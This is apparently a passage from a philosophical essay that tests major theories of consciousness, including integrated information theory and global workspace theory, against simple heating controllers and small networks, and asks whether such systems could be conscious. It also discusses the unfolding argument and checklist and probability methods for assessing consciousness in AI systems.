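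- A theory should explain experiments in which people are sometimes conscious of a stimulus and sometimes not, as when a second picture follows the first so quickly that they may miss the first.
- It should explain how experiments could support it, given that two systems can behave identically and differ inside.
- It should explain why tiny networks that meet its requirements are not conscious, or accept that they are and justify where it draws the line.
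- It should make clear which systems, apart from awake humans, are conscious.

It is hard to pass the last two tests together. Some tiny network usually meets a precise requirement, while a vague one can't be used to judge anything except people. Predictive processing theory, for example, holds that what we perceive is the brain's best prediction of what is causing its input. A network of a few units can predict its input and correct its errors, so it qualifies if that is all the theory requires. Limiting the theory to the brain's kind of prediction would require someone to say what is special about it. Friston's 2018 proposal was precise, but a heating planner met its conditions. The conditions he added in 2026 might exclude the planner, but only if someone specifies how rich a self-model has to be.

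### What each theory requires

According to global workspace theory, groups of neurons compete, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from the winning group to many other processes that can use it. Doerig and colleagues think that two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would be enough to meet the theory's criteria. A heating controller could have a temperature sensor and a smoke detector that compete for one place in memory, and the memory could send its contents to the heater, the alarm and both sensors. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system might also qualify, since it broadcasts information.

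Naccache (2020), who has contributed to the theory since 2001, believes it can overcome the small network argument. One possible reply is that experience requires many specialised processes, each able to use the broadcast information for many purposes. The human brain fits this requirement much better than a heating controller does, but the requirement raises the questions of how many processes are enough and why a system with fewer would have no experience at all.

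According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, which Lamme thinks happens unconsciously. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. If such feedback is sufficient for experience, a system needs only two parts that affect each other, and many household thermostats have them. When the thermostat's metal strip closes the contact, current flows through the anticipator, a short wire that warms the strip. The warmth then helps the strip open the contact and stop the current. Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as accepting that small networks have an almost vanishing form of consciousness.

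Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own states to be conscious. On the loosest reading, any two-stage program qualifies if its second stage represents the first. The controller with two stacked models would then be conscious, because one of its models predicts the output of the other.

Michel and Lau reject this reading in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. They point out that the traditional theory requires something like a thought, and that a few connected units probably cannot have concepts. Their own version, perceptual reality monitoring, requires a mechanism that can distinguish activity the brain generated itself from activity caused by something outside, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, the mechanism must send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

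A simple controller could manage crude versions of the first two abilities, for instance by checking whether a sudden reading of 40 °C agrees with its other sensors. Small devices are excluded mainly by the third ability, which is close to what Block called access consciousness. Michel and Lau's requirement is therefore precise enough to exclude a thermostat, but anyone who thinks a creature could feel warmth without reasoning about it will doubt that the requirement is necessary.

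The philosopher Michael Tye also relates experience to belief. In his 1995 theory, an experience is a state whose content is intentional, nonconceptual, abstract and poised. "Intentional" means that the state represents something, such as warmth in the hand. The content is nonconceptual because a person can see a particular shade of red without a concept of that shade, and abstract because it concerns general features rather than particular objects. It is poised if it stands ready to influence beliefs and desires directly.

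How small a device could meet Tye's conditions depends on what counts as a belief. On some accounts a thermostat's strip represents temperature, but it acts on a switch and not on a separate belief. In the heating planner, a sensor reading changes a stored estimate of the room's temperature, which the planner uses together with a goal. McCarthy might have called that estimate a belief, in which case the planner would seem to qualify. Searle would deny that the planner has any beliefs. Tye has argued that fish and honeybees have experiences, so he doesn't require beliefs as sophisticated as ours, but he does require more than a fixed response.

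Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of where experience had evolved in animals, not as an account of what experience is. An animal with this ability can learn about new and compound stimuli, connect events separated in time, build new associations on old ones, and quickly revise how good or bad it considers something.

A small program could do each of these things on a modest scale. Some of Tagkopoulos and colleagues' simulated cells evolved to handle a rule in which food follows either of two signals but not both. A network can learn this rule with two input units, one internal unit and one output unit. "Unlimited" means that the range of possible associations is practically open-ended, which rules out a network of four units. But 20 on-off sensors have more than a million combinations, and a cheap chip could learn about a great many of them.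 If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right about animals, it is because evolution built this kind of learning together with other abilities that matter for experience, and an engineer could build the learning without those abilities.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a much more definite answer about small systems. It starts from properties that its proponents think every experience must have. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) presents the current version, in which every experience exists for its subject, is specific, unified and structured, and has definite limits. Under the theory, a physical system is conscious if and only if it has corresponding properties, defined by how its parts affect one another.

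Albantakis and colleagues considered adding a sense of time, a self, will and mood to the essential properties of experience. They left them out because we can conceive of experiences without them, and people seem to have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or under drugs. Their view challenges several ideas in the debate about prediction because it implies that an experience need not include any sense of the future, of oneself as an agent, or of things going well or badly.

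The theory measures unity by asking what a system would lose if someone cut the connections between its parts. Let p be the probability that the system's present state gives to a particular next state, and let p_cut be the same probability after random noise replaces the signals across the cut. The loss is

φ = p log₂(p / p_cut)

A similar calculation goes from the present state back to the previous one, and the theory uses the smaller of the two losses. Applying the theory also means finding the system's weakest point, the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever.

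Suppose two units, A and B, are both on, and each copies the other at every step. Both will be on at the next step, so p is 1. If noise replaces the signal from B to A, A has an even chance of being on, so p_cut is ½ and the loss is log₂ 2, or 1. Cutting both connections reduces the probability to ¼, for a loss of 2. Calculating backwards, from the current state to the previous one, gives the same losses. The loss per connection is therefore 1 for both cuts. In a tie, the theory uses the larger total loss, so the pair's integrated information is 2.

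Now suppose the units form a one-way chain, in which A copies an outside signal, B copies A and C copies B. C sends no signals to A or B, so a "cut" from C to the other two changes nothing. The two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0. The chain has no integrated information, however long it is. Albantakis and colleagues explain that a unit belongs to a system only if it can both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it.

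Many overlapping sets of units can score above zero, but according to the theory, only the set with the highest score is conscious. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of three noisy units scores 0.13, a pair within it scores 0.17, and one unit of the pair scores 0.06 by itself. The theory therefore implies that the pair is conscious but the whole network is not. Another quantity, Φ, adds up the integrated information in the relations among the conscious set's parts and is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is.

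*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that under integrated information theory, even a photodiode, a simple light detector, is minimally conscious. A light detector that only passes its signal on doesn't qualify, because the signal travels only one way. In 2014, Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi described a photodiode that does qualify, with two parts they called a detector and a predictor. The predictor stores whether the detector was on a moment ago and, if so, makes it easier for the detector to switch on again. This is a very simple kind of prediction, but the device qualifies because its two parts affect each other, so two units that merely copied each other would qualify too.

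A thermostat with an anticipator might therefore have some integrated information, since the strip and the current affect each other. Without an anticipator, the strip still influences itself through the heater and the room, so the relevant system might include the room. But the atoms within a small part of the strip might affect one another much more strongly, in which case that part would have the higher score, and neither the thermostat nor the room as a whole would be conscious. Nobody can say which of these possibilities is correct. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one.

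Under integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its physical connections, so it matters little whether its program predicts anything. A heating planner and a lookup table that copies its behaviour could run on the same chip. Switching between them changes the contents of the memory but not how the transistors affect one another, so the chip might have much the same small, separate integrated parts with either program. In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to a simple computer that simulated a small network, and concluded that the computer could reproduce everything the network did without having the network's consciousness.

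By contrast, a grid of identical logic gates that does nothing useful could be more conscious than a person, according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. Barrett and colleagues describe an account in which even the feeling that time flows depends on wiring, because it comes from neurons arranged in a directed chain. A one-way chain has zero integrated information by itself, so presumably it would have to be part of a larger system with connections running back. On this account, a system could feel time pass without modelling the future at all, whereas Friston's temporal thickness depends on how far ahead a system's model extends.

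Experiments on people give the theory some support. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain of someone who is awake, the electrical response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response is simpler and stays near the point of stimulation. The method has helped doctors assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues stress that the results are also compatible with other theories, and with a weaker version of this one that claims only a correlation in certain brains. The results therefore give little reason to believe that two connected units have experience.

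### The unfolding objection

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object to the theory's reliance on wiring. A network without feedback can reproduce, to any desired accuracy, anything a network with feedback does over a limited time.

A controller might, for example, smooth its temperature readings by starting with an estimate of 20 °C and moving it halfway towards each new reading. If the readings are 20, 19 and 18 °C, its estimates are 20, 19.5 and 18.75 °C. Each estimate depends on the one before, so the controller contains a loop. An engineer could get the same final estimate without a loop by passing the readings along a one-way chain of memory cells and adding half of the latest reading, a quarter of the one before, an eighth of the first and an eighth of the starting value. A longer series of readings would need a longer chain, but its output would always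 match the loop's.

According to integrated information theory, a feedback loop may have some consciousness, but a chain that produces the same outputs without feedback has none. In principle, a surgeon could replace a person's visual cortex with an implant that had no feedback but produced identical outputs. The patient would report seeing exactly what they saw before. Doerig and colleagues therefore conclude that no experiment based on behaviour or reports could support the theory's claim that feedback matters. Recurrent processing theory faces the same objection.

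Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that the objection assumes a science of consciousness can use only a system's behavior as evidence. Researchers can also examine its internal workings, and they know from their own case that experience exists. They could test the theory in ordinary human brains, where changes in wiring and activity accompany changes in what people report, and then draw inferences about other systems. A theory about internal mechanisms can be scientific even if different mechanisms produce the same behavior, just as a clock with a spring and a clock with a battery can keep identical time.

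The reply is sound for human brains. But while opening a clock shows whether it has a spring, opening a controller shows only its wiring, not whether it feels anything. To extend the reply from people to the controller, we would have to assume that wiring accounts for experience in both, and the unfolded network is a case where someone might doubt this.

A similar objection applies to the view that the heating planner feels something and its lookup table does not. An engineer can confirm that only the planner contains a prediction, but no behavioral test of the two devices could show that the prediction matters for experience.

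### Checklists and probabilities

Since no theory has won general acceptance, some researchers combine several. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, based on global workspace, recurrent processing, higher-order and other theories. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, so they left out integrated information theory, which is incompatible with that assumption. A system that meets more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but meeting all of them would not prove that it is conscious. A 2025 update takes the same approach.

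Three of the indicators concern prediction. The first is that the parts of the system that handle input use predictive coding, in which higher levels predict the activity of lower levels and the lower levels send back the errors. The second, based on Graziano's attention schema theory, is that the system has a predictive model of its own attention that helps it control that attention. The third, listed under embodiment, is that the system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control.

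The heating planner and the Smith predictor both meet the embodiment indicator in a basic form. The planner, for example, chooses among commands using a forward model, which predicts how each command will affect later temperatures. This is only weak evidence that either system feels anything. Engineers build forward models into controllers because heat and materials take time to arrive, and they would do so whether or not the models had anything to do with experience. We have no such complete explanation of why an animal has a forward model or what else comes with it.

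*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a more general method. It distinguishes five levels at which a system's organisation might matter for consciousness: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relation to its environment. The user decides how likely each level is to be the one that matters and rates the evidence about the system at each level. A statistical model then combines these judgements into an overall probability that the system is conscious, an average weighted by the user's confidence in each level.

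As a much simplified example, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that consciousness depends on computation and a 40% chance that it depends on being alive. They give the heating planner a 5% chance of performing the right computations and no chance of being organised like a living thing, so their overall probability that it is conscious is 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. Someone sure that consciousness depends on computation would arrive at 5%, and someone sure that it depends on being alive would arrive at zero, although all three agree about how the planner works.

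Chandaria and colleagues tested their model on a human and a thermostat to check that it gives sensible results, and report that it passed. Passing shows that the model's results match what most people already believe about thermostats, so it can't also be evidence that thermostats feel nothing. For current language models, their illustrative results range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is to those assumptions, not how likely these systems are to be conscious.

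Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, relied more openly on personal judgement. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which beings deserve moral concern. He found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying and called his own probabilities "made-up". He thought mammals, birds and fish were more likely than not to be conscious and insects were unlikely to be, and he presumed that a chess-playing computer was not. Anyone who shares these judgements will presumably think a heating controller is less likely to be conscious than an insect.

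Muehlhauser examined his moral intuitions using three real or imaginary programs. The first only keeps increasing a variable called "my_pain". The second plays the video game *Super Mario* by searching through possible sequences of moves. The third, which he only sketched, plays a puzzle game in a way that arguably shows some accepted indicators of consciousness. He expected readers to share his intuitions about some cases but not others.

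Renaming the first program's "my_pain" variable to "counter" would not change what the program does, so the name is not evidence of pain. Likewise, the name "misery" for a quantity the Neurothermostat calculated is not evidence that it felt misery. The game-playing program is harder to dismiss under Friston's 2018 criterion because it predicts the consequences of its own moves and chooses among them.

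### Five devices compared

The table applies the main criteria to five heating controllers. The self-dependent controller runs on a battery that it has to keep warm and charged. "Loosely read" means that the simplest possible version of a feature counts.

| Criterion | On-off thermostat | PID controller | Model predictive controller | Controller with two stacked self-models | Self-dependent controller |
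|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, loosely read | With an anticipator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through its battery |
| Global workspace, loosely read | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Represents its own processing | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tye's theory | No | No | If its estimates are beliefs | If its predictions are beliefs | If its estimates are beliefs |
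| Unlimited associative learning | No | No | No | No | No |
| Integrated information | Possibly, with an anticipator | Depends on the circuit | Depends on the circuit | Depends on the circuit | Depends on the circuit |
| Predicts the results of its possible actions | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its own survival is at stake | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A PID controller has a minimal kind of recurrence because it adds each new error to a running total of past errors. The planner does too, because each simulated temperature is the starting point for the next. The stacked controller partly meets the workspace criterion because its second model sends predictions to other equipment, but those predictions don't have to compete with other signals to be sent.

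The planner does better than the thermostat on the criterion that explicitly concerns predicting actions, and perhaps on Tye's. Prediction makes little or no difference on the others. A thermostat with an anticipator has recurrence, as the planner does, and integrated information depends on the hardware. Predicting the room's temperature doesn't give a controller a workspace, knowledge of its own states, or anything that can go well or badly for it.

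An engineer could combine the last three designs in one controller and add a small workspace. The controller would then meet nearly every criterion in the table that allows a loose reading, and its program might still be short. Most people would probably be no more inclined to think it felt the cold. They might be wrong, but if they are right, either the criteria leave out something essential or the loose readings leave out what matters in the criteria.

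### Replies to overgeneration

A defender of a theory can accept that very small systems have very simple minds. Barrett and colleagues do not think it a problem that integrated information theory implies that space is filled with very simple forms of consciousness, or something close to it. This position is consistent, and common sense about thermostats is not strong evidence against it, since we would find the idea strange whether or not it was true. It also does not imply that such systems suffer, because a very simple experience might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

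If very small networks can be conscious, it is unclear how their minds combine. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate three-neuron networks, each with its own consciousness. The result might be one mind, two, or several new ones made of different groups of neurons. A human brain contains billions of small networks, yet a person seems to have a single experience.

Under integrated information theory, only the set with the highest score is conscious. This rule gives a definite result, but it has a strange consequence. If someone gradually strengthened the third unit's connections in Albantakis and colleagues' example, the whole network's score might rise from 0.13 to just above the pair's. The pair's experience would then end and a different one would begin, even though the physical change was tiny. Chalmers objected to experience appearing suddenly between one system and a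 slightly larger one, and anyone who shares his intuition should find this sudden switch uncomfortable too.

Accepting that very small systems can have experience also makes prediction less important. If two parts that affect each other are enough for experience, reactive devices have it too, and prediction at most changes the kind of experience a device has.

Another reply is that a feature counts only on a large enough scale, as with many properties in ordinary physics. A glass of water is liquid but three water molecules are not, and there is no exact number at which they become liquid. Consciousness might likewise require a very large workspace or a very rich self-model, with no sharp threshold for how large or how rich. If so, the small network argument shows only that three units are too few.

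We accept that many water molecules together can be liquid, though a single one can't, because we understand how their movements make water flow. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why broadcasting to a thousand processes should produce experience when broadcasting to three does not. The long row of neurons shows that numbers alone are not enough, and, as Chalmers pointed out, a defender who appeals to complexity still has to say what the complexity makes possible. There may well be a minimum scale, but choosing one in order to exclude thermostats provides no independent reason to exclude them.

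A more modest approach treats the criteria as evidence only in systems that already resemble animals in many ways. This fits how researchers obtained their evidence. In a typical experiment, they briefly show people a picture, which people sometimes see and sometimes miss, and look for what differs in their brains. The participants are awake and conscious throughout, so the experiment can reveal what makes the difference in a brain like ours, but not whether the same feature would produce experience without the rest of the brain. Doerig and colleagues make a related point about a six-neuron model of binocular rivalry, which they regard as a model of rivalry and not of consciousness.

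Broadcasting, recurrence or prediction of one's own actions might be good evidence of experience in a fish but almost worthless as evidence in a heating controller. Similarly, a pulse is good evidence that an unconscious person is alive, but nobody concludes that a pump with a regular beat is alive. Whyte and colleagues took this approach when they restricted their minimal theory to humans and animals with similar brains.

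This reply seems the best of the three, because it keeps what the experiments support without inventing a threshold. However, it means that the theories support no conclusion about simple devices either way. It also requires deciding which resemblances to animals matter. Seth would choose metabolism and self-maintenance, while a functionalist would choose the overall organisation of perception, memory and action. The two choices lead to mostly the same conclusions about a fish, but to different ones about a machine that was organised like an animal but not alive. Experiments on people have not shown which choice is right.
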